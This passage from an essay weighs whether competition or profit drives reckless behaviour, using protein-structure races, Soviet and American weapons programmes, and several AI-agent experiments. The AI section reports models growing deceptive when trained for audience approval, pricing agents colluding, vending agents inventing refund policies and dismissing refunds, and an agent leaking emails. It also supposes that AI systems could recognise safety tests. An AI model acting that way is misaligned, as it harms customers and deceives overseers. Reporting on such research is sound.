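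Pacific Gas and Electric is a Californian company with shareholders, and most of its customers have no other company to deliver their electricity. In 2018 one of its old power lines started the Camp Fire, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The case shows that a profit-seeking company can neglect safety even without pressure from rivals. But it is a single case in a regulated industry, so it can't show how often monopolies behave this way or whether competition would have made the company more careful.

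Economists usually expect competition to improve quality. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which competition led car dealers and supermarkets to keep more goods in stock, but other studies found the opposite among factories and retailers. Larger markets also have better newspapers and more good restaurants per person.

These results are compatible with the emissions study. Competition pushes firms to give customers what they want, and a driver may want both a well-stocked showroom and a pass certificate for a dirty car, though only the certificate harms other people. Similarly, when a third agency began to compete in rating companies' debts, ratings went up because the companies being rated paid for the ratings. This also fits Tsoy's model, where competition makes AI firms invest more in preventing harms that customers can often notice.

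### Scientists racing for the same protein

The closest test of the competition thesis comes from people who compete hard but not for profit. Scientists, for example, get most of the credit for a discovery if they publish it first. Charles Darwin complained that naming species after whoever first described them put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive calculates or checks several measures of quality, including how sharp the X-ray data are and how well the proposed shape fits them, so scientists can't inflate these scores. The economist Matt Clancy explains in his newsletter that Hill and Stein could see who was working on the same protein at the same time because scientists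 also report when they took their sample to be X-rayed.

Their theory starts with a scientist who must decide when to stop improving her work. Each extra month improves it less than the month before. She thinks there is a probability *g* that somebody else is working on the same protein. If so, she thinks that person is equally likely to have started at any time within Δ months of her own start. If both plan to work for the same time, an extra month raises her chance of finishing second by *g*/(2Δ). If Δ is 10 months, the increase is 2 percentage points when *g* is 0.4 and 5 points when she is certain she has a rival.

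She would still get some credit if she finished second. Hill and Stein measured the loss in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). According to Kellogg Insight's summary (2025), the second team is nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal, and its paper gets 21 percent fewer citations. If credit is proportional to citations, an extra month in the example reduces her expected credit by about 0.4 percent when *g* is 0.4, and by about 1.2 percent when a rival is certain. Ignoring ordinary impatience, she should stop once another month would improve her work by less than that, so she works less carefully when a rival is more likely.

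More scientists try to start work on important proteins, so *g* is higher for them. The theory therefore predicts that scientists will do their most important work least carefully.

To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts known in advance such as the protein's species, its type and the number of earlier papers about it. They examined 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. Among scientists with the usual reasons to race, those working on important proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those working on unimportant ones (the 10th percentile). They also finished the measured part of the work about two and a half months sooner, and its quality was about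 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins may be harder to study, but this seems to explain little of the gap in quality, which shrank by only about a tenth after allowing for protein size, a strong predictor of difficulty. Careless scientists choosing important proteins can't fully explain the gap either, because a substantial gap remained between important and unimportant projects led by the same scientist.

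Hill and Stein's most useful comparison is with structural-genomics groups, which governments funded to map as many kinds of protein as possible and share the results. These groups had much less reason to care about finishing first, and only 19 percent of their structures led to a journal article, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If important proteins are harder to map, they should be harder for these groups too, so subtracting the groups' drop in quality on important proteins from other scientists' drop should leave the part that racing causes. The results below are Hill and Stein's estimates multiplied by the gap in predicted citations between important and unimportant proteins.

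| Important proteins compared with unimportant ones | Structural-genomics groups | Other scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality, in standard deviations** | −0.26 | −0.65 | −0.39 |
| **Time spent** | 1.8 months more | 2.5 months less | 4.3 months less |

The two groups did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but on important ones the genomics groups slowed down while the other scientists hurried. The method assumes that, apart from the effect of racing, important proteins are no harder for one group than for the other. This could be wrong, since the genomics groups had larger teams and may have coped better with difficult proteins. On the other hand, they sometimes published, so they may have felt some pressure to race, in which case the subtraction would remove part of the effect it is meant to measure.

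Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species, because human proteins are more attractive to study for their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, and the quality of the work on them was about 0.2 standard deviations lower, even though the proteins were slightly simpler. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

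Proteins that were definitely in a race had almost the same quality as the rest, which weakens the case. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals exist, and that the archive reveals only races in which both teams nearly finished. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the case rests on the indirect comparisons.

These studies are good evidence that rivalry can make people cut corners when no investor is demanding a profit. A critic of capitalism can answer that scientists still compete for jobs and grants, and that some in the racing group worked in industry. The genomics groups had both less to gain from publishing and less to fear from rivals, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rivalry from that of the personal reward for winning.

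Non-profit hospitals also behave this way. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2010 study by their co-author Jason Snyder, in which liver-transplant centres facing competition exaggerated how ill their patients were by putting them in intensive care unnecessarily. This moved the patients up the queue for a liver. Because competing centres did the same, patients' health was affected about as much as if every centre had been honest.

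Most of these findings fit on the grid of rivalry and profit, though not always neatly.

| | Rivals | No rival, or little rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Private profit** | Garages with neighbours and carmakers cheat more as competition increases | Lone garages are slightly stricter, but Pacific Gas and Electric neglected safety |
| **No private profit** | Structural biologists rush, and transplant centres exaggerate | Structural-genomics groups take more time over important proteins |

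The online experiments and the mouse experiment belong mostly in the top row, because participants kept what they earned, and they compare that row's two columns. The stations that tested their owners' vehicles belong in the right column, in the top row if a company owned them and in the bottom row if a city or university did.

### How far this applies to a few large AI developers

The online experiments are the weakest evidence about AI companies, because their participants competed with strangers for small sums in a single session. The heads of AI companies may spend years competing for a fortune against people they know.

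The garage results are a reason not to assume that an industry with few companies is safe, because a garage's first competitor had the largest effect. Unlike the owner of a large fish farm, a garage suffers almost none of the pollution it allows. An AI company is in a similar position when the harm it risks would fall mainly on strangers.

Competition among garages did little harm when the emissions test was hard to fake, but governments have no AI test as simple as reading a car's computer. Volkswagen's engineers had to build a device to detect emissions tests, whereas a misaligned AI system might learn to recognise a safety test without its developers intending it. Even an honest company could then approve a dangerous system.

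Structural biologists hurried even though the loser of a race still received most of the citations. AI developers who expect the winner to take nearly everything have a much stronger reason to hurry. But they can see at least some of what their rivals release, while the biologists in Hill and Stein's theory learn nothing about a rival until the race is over. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can more easily slow down together when they can watch each other.

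The damage from rushed protein work was also mostly repairable. Other teams later produced better versions of many poor structures, at about $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. Some AI failures, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, could be repaired too, but nobody would be left to redo the work if people lost control of a system and it killed everyone.

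## Experiments in which AI models are trained or set to compete

Researchers can also run competitions between AI models, which cost less than human participants and are easy to restart under different conditions. The best-known example is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), named after Alexander's essay. Batu El and James Zou, of Stanford University, trained language models to win over an audience. The models generally became more persuasive and, in most of the tests, less honest.

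### How "Moloch's Bargain" worked

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from their Amazon descriptions, campaign statements for US congressional candidates from their biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. Simulated voters and social media users replaced the customers in the other two settings.

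The trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. To measure misconduct, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. A pitch counted as deceptive if it would probably be an unfair or deceptive business practice. Other questions covered charged populist language and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. "Disinformation" meant any number that wasn't in the source, so the test would miss a false story without numbers and flag a true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere.

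Some of the misconduct was rather mild. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

### What the percentages mean

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent rise in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behaviour.

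The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a gain of "6.3 percent" means that the trained model won about 56 percent of its contests against the untrained one. The misconduct figures are relative increases, and most start from a low base. Disinformation, for example, rose 188.6 percent, from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. A commenter on Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of that percentage.

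Two of the three pairs also combine results from different runs. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points but its deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing came from training Llama with text feedback. In the elections, the gain in votes came from Llama, while both misconduct figures came from Qwen. The table below groups the results by run.

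| Setting and run | Gain, in points | Misconduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | Deceptive marketing | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| **Sales:** Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | Deceptive marketing | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Sales:** Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | Deceptive marketing | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| **Elections:** Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
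| | | Populism | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Elections:** Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| **Social media:** Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| **Social media:** Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Harmful behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of misconduct. In the other two, Llama's disinformation on social media fell even though its posts became more popular.

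The 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing is fragile because it comes entirely from one run. El and Zou ran each check three times, and in the other two runs GPT-4o flagged 2.54 percent of Llama's pitches both before training and after text feedback.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and deceptive marketing rose again, by an average of 19 and 18 percent respectively. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6 percent. No independent team seems to have replicated the study yet.

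Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. In a test, 38 participants chose a pitch from Llama trained with text feedback over one from the untrained model in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. Deception can explain little of this advantage. Training made an extra 0.3 percent of pitches deceptive, so even if each of those turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 points of a gain of about 6. In the sales setting at least, the deception that GPT-4o could detect looks more like a side effect of the training than a requirement for success.

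### Rivalry, or the approval of an audience?

During training, each draft competed only with another draft from the same model. A monopolist testing two advertisements on its customers and keeping the more popular one would be doing much the same, as would a state broadcaster choosing between two versions of a news bulletin. In the final contest, the opponent was an untrained model that didn't adapt, so no race to the bottom could start. The models earned nothing, so the experiment can't show what difference profit makes.

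A better experiment would compare three groups of models trained on the same number of examples. In the first, each model would write one pitch at a time for a customer who could either buy the product or buy nothing, and would learn from the pitches that sold. In the second, two separately trained models would sell competing products over many rounds, each learning from the sales it won. In the third, the models would learn from drafts that the researchers picked at random.

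If the first group became as deceptive as the second, seeking the audience's approval would be enough to explain the effect. If only the second group kept getting more deceptive from round to round, that would be good evidence of a race to the bottom. If the third group also got more deceptive, the retraining itself would be the cause. This last possibility is a serious one, because Qwen's pitches became more deceptive with rejection fine-tuning even though its sales hardly changed.

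The study illustrates how selection can encourage misconduct without bad intentions. The instructions prohibited false claims, but training on popularity alone still made most kinds of misconduct more common. Developers could select against misconduct at the same time, though El and Zou warn that no set of checks would catch everything. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

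### Pricing agents that avoid competing

Competition can also protect people, and AI models can harm them by avoiding it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two AI agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each item cost $1 to make. After every round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales. The agents couldn't message each other. They were told to maximise long-run profit, and their instructions didn't suggest cooperating.

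The paper's formula for demand gives these approximate results for a single round:

| Prices | Units each firm sells | Profit each firm makes |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | 47 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.93, the price a monopolist would set | 36 | $34 |
| One charges $1.93 and the other $1.66 | 21 and 63 | $20 and $41 |

The sellers are in a multipolar trap. Both would like to keep the price at $1.93, but either can gain by undercutting the other, and if they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to $1.47. Their customers benefit from the trap, because the price would be almost a third higher if the sellers escaped it.

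Fish and her colleagues tested agents running on GPT-4 with two sets of instructions, doing 21 runs with each, and the agents set prices above the competitive level under both. Agents told not to do anything that undermined profitability earned close to a monopolist's profit. Telling agents instead that a lower price usually sells more led them to set lower prices than the first group. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

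The agents kept prices high much as human cartels do. When one cut its price, the other tended to respond with cuts that faded over several rounds. Fish and her colleagues also returned to earlier points in some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, after which it charged more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the ability to respond to a rival supports restraint that protects the public, but here it helped the agents keep prices high at customers' expense.

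More sellers may make collusion harder, but the evidence is mixed. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) measures profit on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (a monopolist's profit). In one comparison, two agents reached 0.44 and three reached 0.15. In other set-ups, however, three agents reached 0.42 and 0.64. Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different products without communicating directly.

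### Vending machines with and without rivals

Some later experiments have given AI agents a business to run. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes one by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard, who worked with the company Andon Labs. They asked 20 models to run a simulated vending machine for a year and maximise its profits. Some agents worked alone, and others shared a market with three rivals they could email.

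This design includes the comparison that El and Zou's lacks, but the article doesn't give separate rates of misconduct for the two groups. Some of the misconduct it describes doesn't require a rival. Agents invented company policies to avoid refunds, and because they had to pay for their own computing time, some began dismissing most refund requests without reviewing them.

Price-fixing does require rivals, and here it came from their cooperation. Three agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one found another undercutting the agreed prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in a related Andon Labs test, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

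Competition doesn't always favour the agent that treats customers worst. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol may have won because it was better at the rest of the job. But the two models had the same goal and worked in the same market, so the difference in refunds is weak evidence that the character of whoever holds a position matters.

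### Sharing a resource

Fishing from a common lake is closer to Alexander's example. In the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), AI agents must share a resource without exhausting it. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the agents are five copies of the same model, and each privately decides every month how much to take.

All but the most powerful models failed to keep the resource going, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. When the agents couldn't talk to one another, they overused the resource by 22 percent. The resource lasted four months longer when each agent was asked to consider what would happen if everybody acted as it did.

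That last result suggests that some of the agents were short-sighted rather than trapped. Steve knew what he was doing to the lake, but the analysis of what these models wrote suggests that they often failed to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. A single agent with a lake to itself might make the same mistake, so running the experiment with one agent would be a useful control.

Conversation helped even though there was no equivalent of Alexander's king to punish broken promises. The result may not carry over to companies, because five copies of one model probably find it easier to agree than five rivals with different owners. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may plan better.

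### What "Agents of Chaos" tested

In February 2026, a paper seemed to provide evidence the other experiments lacked. A post on X, which Sharma (2026) copied to a blog on 25 February, claimed that the paper showed AI agents in "competitive or open environments" drifting towards manipulation and collusion. The columnist Paul Budde wrote in Independent Australia that the agents had interacted in "profit-driven competitive environments", and used the paper to argue that the economic system is the real danger. Digital Today said the behaviour arose from incentives alone, without malicious prompts.

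*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with six AI agents set up as personal assistants, with email accounts and access to their own computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them, and malicious prompts were central to the method. There was no market, and the agents had no profits to earn or contest to win.

Most of the failures were lapses in security and common sense. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, and also gave a list of 124 emails to someone who had no right to see them. The closest the agents came to hostility toward each other was when one tried to persuade others to shut down, but a researcher had planted that instruction in a document the agent treated as its constitution.

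Some of the agents also cooperated. One taught another how to download research papers, and Bau Lab (2026), the project's website, reports that the same two worked together to resist a recurring attempt at manipulation without being told to. Some of the coverage was accurate, including MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agents Go Rogue in Real World Tests*, which described a test of agents with real access to email and other systems.

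A study by the AI company Anthropic comes closer to testing rivalry without profit. *When AI Agents Clash* describes how researchers had three Claude agents, with nothing to sell, work on the same software project under incompatible instructions. It warns that such arrangements can quickly lead to sabotage and escalation. But the researchers built the conflict into the instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents would turn on one another when their goals left room for agreement.

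## Dangerous technology without private profit: the Soviet Union and China

Lovely posted his Jacobin cover story on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. One reader objected to his slogan, "capitalism versus humanity". The Soviet Union wasn't capitalist, the reader wrote, but it built nuclear and biological weapons and seemed no more careful with them than capitalist countries were. In 1980 it also spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany.

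Another reader partly defended Lovely, arguing that AI needs huge numbers of computer chips, and that under capitalism whoever buys the chips keeps the income from them. A planned economy could spend 20 percent of its GDP on computers, but the officials who decided this would gain little more from it than anyone else, so they would have less reason to do it. The first reader accepted that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but doubted that the difference was big enough to make the economic system a useful way of thinking about extinction.

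Lovely replied that the philosopher David Chalmers had also told him that socialist societies, too, would feel strong pressure to build advanced AI. But Lovely found it interesting that the leading laboratories were all corporations, and he still thought that firms pass risks on to the public more readily than governments do.

Soviet history supports the second reader on computers, because rivalry between ministries slowed a technology that no official stood to get rich from. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters describes how the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network in the early 1960s to help run the planned economy. Ministries resisted it because they feared losing power to one another, and in 1970 the Politburo, the party's top committee, approved only a much smaller version.

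A slower programme can still be a careless one, though, and on carelessness the weapons programmes are better evidence.

### Two plutonium plants

During the Cold War, the Hanford plant in Washington State and the Mayak plant in the Urals made plutonium for American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Hanford began operating in 1944 and produced more than two-thirds of the estimated 111 tonnes of American plutonium, according to the National Governors Association's *Hanford Site* (2021). In her book *Plutopia*, the historian Kate Brown found that the two plants had polluted their surroundings on a similar scale.

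The amount of that pollution is uncertain. In an interview, the Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), Brown put it at about 350 million curies from each plant, against 50 to 100 million from the Chernobyl accident. (A curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second.) The introduction to a Physics World podcast with her, *Plutonium's toxic legacy*, gives at least 200 million curies from each. The comparison with Chernobyl is also uncertain, because the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that accident's total release at the equivalent of roughly 380 million curies, about half of it in gases that disperse quickly. Brown's totals for the two plants are about the same, which matters more for comparing economic systems than the exact amounts.

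Her interview gives this picture of the two:

| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| **Who ran it** | DuPont, then General Electric, for the federal government | The Soviet state |
| **Waste in the river** | 19,000 curies a day into the Columbia at the peak | 3.2 million curies over three years into the Techa |
| **Who did the dirtiest jobs** | Soldiers and migrant workers, many from minorities | Soldiers and prisoners |
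| **Who blew the whistle** | Nobody until the 1980s | One KGB agent |

Both plants had accidents, but Brown says most of the pollution came from normal operation. Workers put the waste into rivers, trenches and holes in the ground, and released it through smokestacks.

She attributes this partly to the towns that the two governments built for the permanent staff. Soviet officials had studied the fenced American town at Los Alamos and copied it. Workers at Mayak earned about 30 percent more than other working-class people nearby, and their shops were as well stocked as those of the leadership in Moscow. In Richland, the town next to Hanford, the federal government owned everything and there were no elections. The contractors chose which businesses could open, gave each a monopoly, and then had to set prices when the monopolists overcharged. Visiting journalists wondered whether the town was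 fascist or socialist.

Brown writes that "residents gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights". When a permanent worker's badge showed too high a radiation dose, managers moved that worker to a less contaminated job and gave the old one to a temporary worker. Any illness that temporary workers developed after leaving never appeared in the plant's records.

Secrecy affected health research differently in the Soviet Union and the United States. Mayak's managers didn't tell villagers who drank from and bathed in the Techa what was in the water. Soviet doctors later examined these villagers every year and followed their families for four generations. Brown thinks they felt free to do this because the state could suppress the findings. American officials, who might have had to publish theirs, tended to avoid such studies. One source told her that of course they could have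 done them, "but what if we had found something?" Brown says 97 percent of people in the Techa communities have some chronic health problem. Without figures for similar villages on clean rivers, it's hard to know how much of that the waste caused.

### What hurry and profit contributed at Hanford

Radioactive iodine gives the clearest evidence that hurry did damage. Hanford released about 725,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957, according to the campaign group Columbia Riverkeeper (2026). To extract plutonium, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which freed the iodine as a gas. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution was to let the fuel stand before dissolving it. A quarter of the iodine is left after 16 days, and about one part in 4,000 after 96 days.

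In 1945, when the army wanted plutonium for its first bombs, the plant dissolved fuel that had cooled for only a short time. Most of the iodine escaped in those early years. The plant later let fuel cool longer and fitted filters, and releases fell steeply.

The cut in releases came while the arms race was intensifying, so the race can't have ruled out every precaution. But it did lead to one deliberate exception. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days and left the filters off. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting a plutonium plant from the air, and it assumed that Soviet plants were processing their fuel just as quickly. The experiment, called the Green Run, spread radioactive iodine over farms and towns, whose residents learned about it in 1986.

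Profit explains little of this. DuPont ran Hanford until 1946 for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government took on the liability. General Electric's later contracts may have been worth more to it, but neither firm sold plutonium in a market or could lose customers to a cheaper supplier. Although companies ran Hanford, it belongs in the same part of the grid as Mayak, with rivals but almost no private profit.

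That limits what we can learn from the comparison. It's good evidence that removing profit doesn't make people careful, since Mayak had no owners to enrich and still poisoned a river. But it can't show that profit is harmless, because nobody has run a plutonium plant for profit in an open market. Rivalry also explains the early rush better than it explains what followed. According to the State of Oregon's *About Hanford*, at least 63 of the site's 177 underground tanks have leaked, losing an estimated one million gallons of highly radioactive waste. Sound tanks would have cost money but wouldn't have slowed plutonium production much. Officials could neglect the tanks because the people at risk didn't know enough to object.

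### Biological weapons after the treaty

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The arms-control scholar Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the Americans. Nixon signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

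At about the time Nixon was closing his programme, the Soviet government decided to build up a very large one. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls this "essentially the opposite" decision. The Soviet programme used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria and viruses more useful to an army than natural ones, and it continued long after the treaty took effect. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines.

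No company was making money from any of this, so capitalism doesn't easily explain it. Competition explains it only slightly better, because the Soviet Union sped up its work just when its main rival dropped out.

Part of the answer may be that Soviet officials didn't believe the Americans had stopped. The convention has no inspectors, so neither side could check. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study also hurried because of rivals who might not exist. But an official who believed the Americans had stopped would have had an even better reason to build, since a secret weapon is most valuable when nobody else has it.

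Personal ambition also played a part. Former participants say the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetics could produce new weapons. Soviet molecular biology was years behind the West and short of money, partly because Stalin had let the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko ruin the field. The army had a large budget that could pay for the field's recovery, and it did not need the research published. So some of the pressure to develop these weapons came from scientists competing for state funds.

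The programme's best-known accident happened in 1979 at Compound 19, a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how a clogged filter was removed from an exhaust vent and not replaced before the machinery ran for several hours. Anthrax drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town, and most of the exposed workers died within a week. The Soviet authorities counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

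Alexander's fish farmer Steve took out his filter to save money, but nobody gained from the missing filter at Sverdlovsk. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes it to a miscommunication after the filter was removed for cleaning. A capitalist factory could have made the same mistake. But rivalry helps explain why a city had a secret anthrax factory at all, and secrecy made the mistake more deadly, because doctors who don't know that people have inhaled anthrax lose time in treating them.

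The Sverdlovsk accident alone doesn't show that the Soviet Union was worse than capitalist countries. The same study calls it the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the convention took effect. *Anthrax revisited* reports that at least eight nations had, or probably had, offensive programmes that included anthrax, and any of them might have concealed accidents more successfully.

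### Whether Chernobyl counts

The reader who objected to Lovely's slogan also cited Chernobyl. In April 1986, a reactor at this Soviet power station exploded while operators were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. The reactor became unstable at low power, and inserting its control rods could briefly speed up the reaction before slowing it down. In 1992, a safety panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Soviet specialists had known about these weaknesses but the operators had not.

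The Chernobyl station sold its electricity to the state at a planned price. It had no competitor, and the Soviet Union wasn't racing anyone to build that type of reactor. The accident therefore fits the example of the lake with a single planner. It shows that disasters can happen without a profit motive, but it doesn't support the claim that they come from rivalry.

A defender of the competition thesis can find some rivalry in the Soviet case. Soviet managers earned bonuses and promotions by meeting deadlines, and the managers of this reactor had accepted it as finished in the last days of 1983 although it hadn't passed the turbine test. People who write about AI risk sometimes argue that even a communist world government would contain competition, because researchers and officials would still want funding and prestige. That's true, but if those ambitions count, any organisation with more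 than one ambitious person is an example of competition, and no disaster could count against the thesis. It seems better to admit that some recklessness comes from neither the market nor competition.

At Hanford, on the Techa and at Chernobyl, the people in charge could hide the danger from those who would suffer from it, and their ability to do so did not depend on profit or on a close rival. State ownership doesn't have to work like that. A state-owned company runs France's reactors under a separate regulator, and France has had no accident on Chernobyl's scale. Lovely expects governments to take account of the risk to outsiders, but whether they do therefore depends on whether the outsiders can find out about the risk and punish the government for it.

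### Cliff and the argument that the Soviet Union was capitalist

Some Marxists avoid the Soviet objection by denying that the Soviet Union was an exception. The best-known version of this argument comes from Tony Cliff, who founded the group that became Britain's Socialist Workers Party. He circulated it in 1948 and developed it in the book now called *State Capitalism in Russia*.

Cliff accepted that Soviet factories didn't compete as the Staffordshire potteries had. The state owned nearly all of them and decided what they made, so the country, taken by itself, resembled a single factory. But stronger industrial powers might invade. To match their tanks and aircraft, the Soviet rulers needed steel and machine tools, and to get those they had to limit workers' food and clothing. In Cliff's view, military pressure from the West affected the Soviet state as Marx's coercive laws of competition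 affect a firm, and the officials who ran the state took the role of the capitalist.

In the figures he used, machinery, materials and other goods for further production rose from about 33 percent of Soviet industrial output in 1927–28 to 61 percent in 1940. Stalin justified the effort in 1931 by saying that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up, or others would crush it. A factory owner afraid of competitors would have understood that reason. This record also weakens the claim that officials in a planned economy have little incentive to accumulate, since Soviet officials did so rapidly, though in steel rather than computers.

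Other Marxists rejected the theory. The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel argued that capitalist competition means competing to sell things, and tanks don't have to be sold on a market. A firm goes bankrupt if its goods are too expensive, but an army can keep accepting expensive tanks for decades.

Cliff's reply combines a historical claim with a choice about terminology. The historical claim, that military rivalry drove Soviet accumulation, can be roughly tested. If so, investment should have risen when the threat from abroad grew and eased when the threat receded. The first five-year plan did follow a war scare in 1927, when Britain broke off relations. But a grain shortage and Stalin's struggle with his opponents in the party came at the same time, so the timing is only suggestive.

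Cliff's choice to call the Soviet system capitalist is a matter of definition. No observation could prove it wrong, because he already knew that the system had no private owners and no real market in factories. He counts it as capitalist because rivals compelled it to accumulate. By that standard, Brenner's feudal lords, who had their own arms race, come close to qualifying too. Cliff could exclude them because they didn't employ wage workers in industry. That is a real difference, but the pressure came from armed rivals in both cases.

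If "capitalism" means any industrial society that rivals force to accumulate, the Soviet example doesn't count against the capitalism thesis, but that thesis is then the same as the competition thesis. Cliff thought that workers couldn't build socialism in one country while hostile powers surrounded it. This implies, in agreement with people who blame Moloch, that nationalising one country's AI laboratories would leave the main pressure on them in place.

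### Thompson's "exterminism" and its socialist critics

The historian E. P. Thompson stopped trying to trace the arms race to capitalism. His essay "Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization" appeared in *New Left Review* in 1980, as NATO prepared to station new American missiles in Europe. The title plays on Lenin's description of imperialism as the highest stage of capitalism. Thompson complained that the left kept looking for a rational interest behind the arms race, usually an American one, when the race no longer served anyone's interest.

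Thompson described weapons laboratories, arms factories, military staffs and security services in each bloc, all of which needed the enemy to justify their budgets. A new missile on one side gave the other its best argument for building one too, so the hawks in Washington and Moscow kept each other employed. Thompson thought this structure had grown until it shaped the economy, politics and culture of both societies, and that it would probably end in the extermination of multitudes, whether or not anyone decided on it. He called the features that pushed both societies in that direction "exterminism".

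Thompson, a socialist, made this argument 34 years before Alexander's very similar account of arms races. The main difference is that each of Thompson's rivals contains people who benefit from the race even while their country loses by it. This makes a mutual halt harder than it appears in payoff tables, which treat each country as a single player.

Several socialists disputed this in a collection called *Exterminism and Cold War* (1982). Raymond Williams worried that treating weapons as an independent force would make people feel helpless and take attention away from those who had ordered them. Many critics of Moloch would later make the same complaint. Mike Davis denied that the two blocs were alike. He argued that American nuclear weapons supported an effort to contain revolutions in poorer countries, so the arms race was part of a conflict about capitalism. The Soviet dissidents Roy and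 Zhores Medvedev thought that Moscow had mostly been reacting to Washington.

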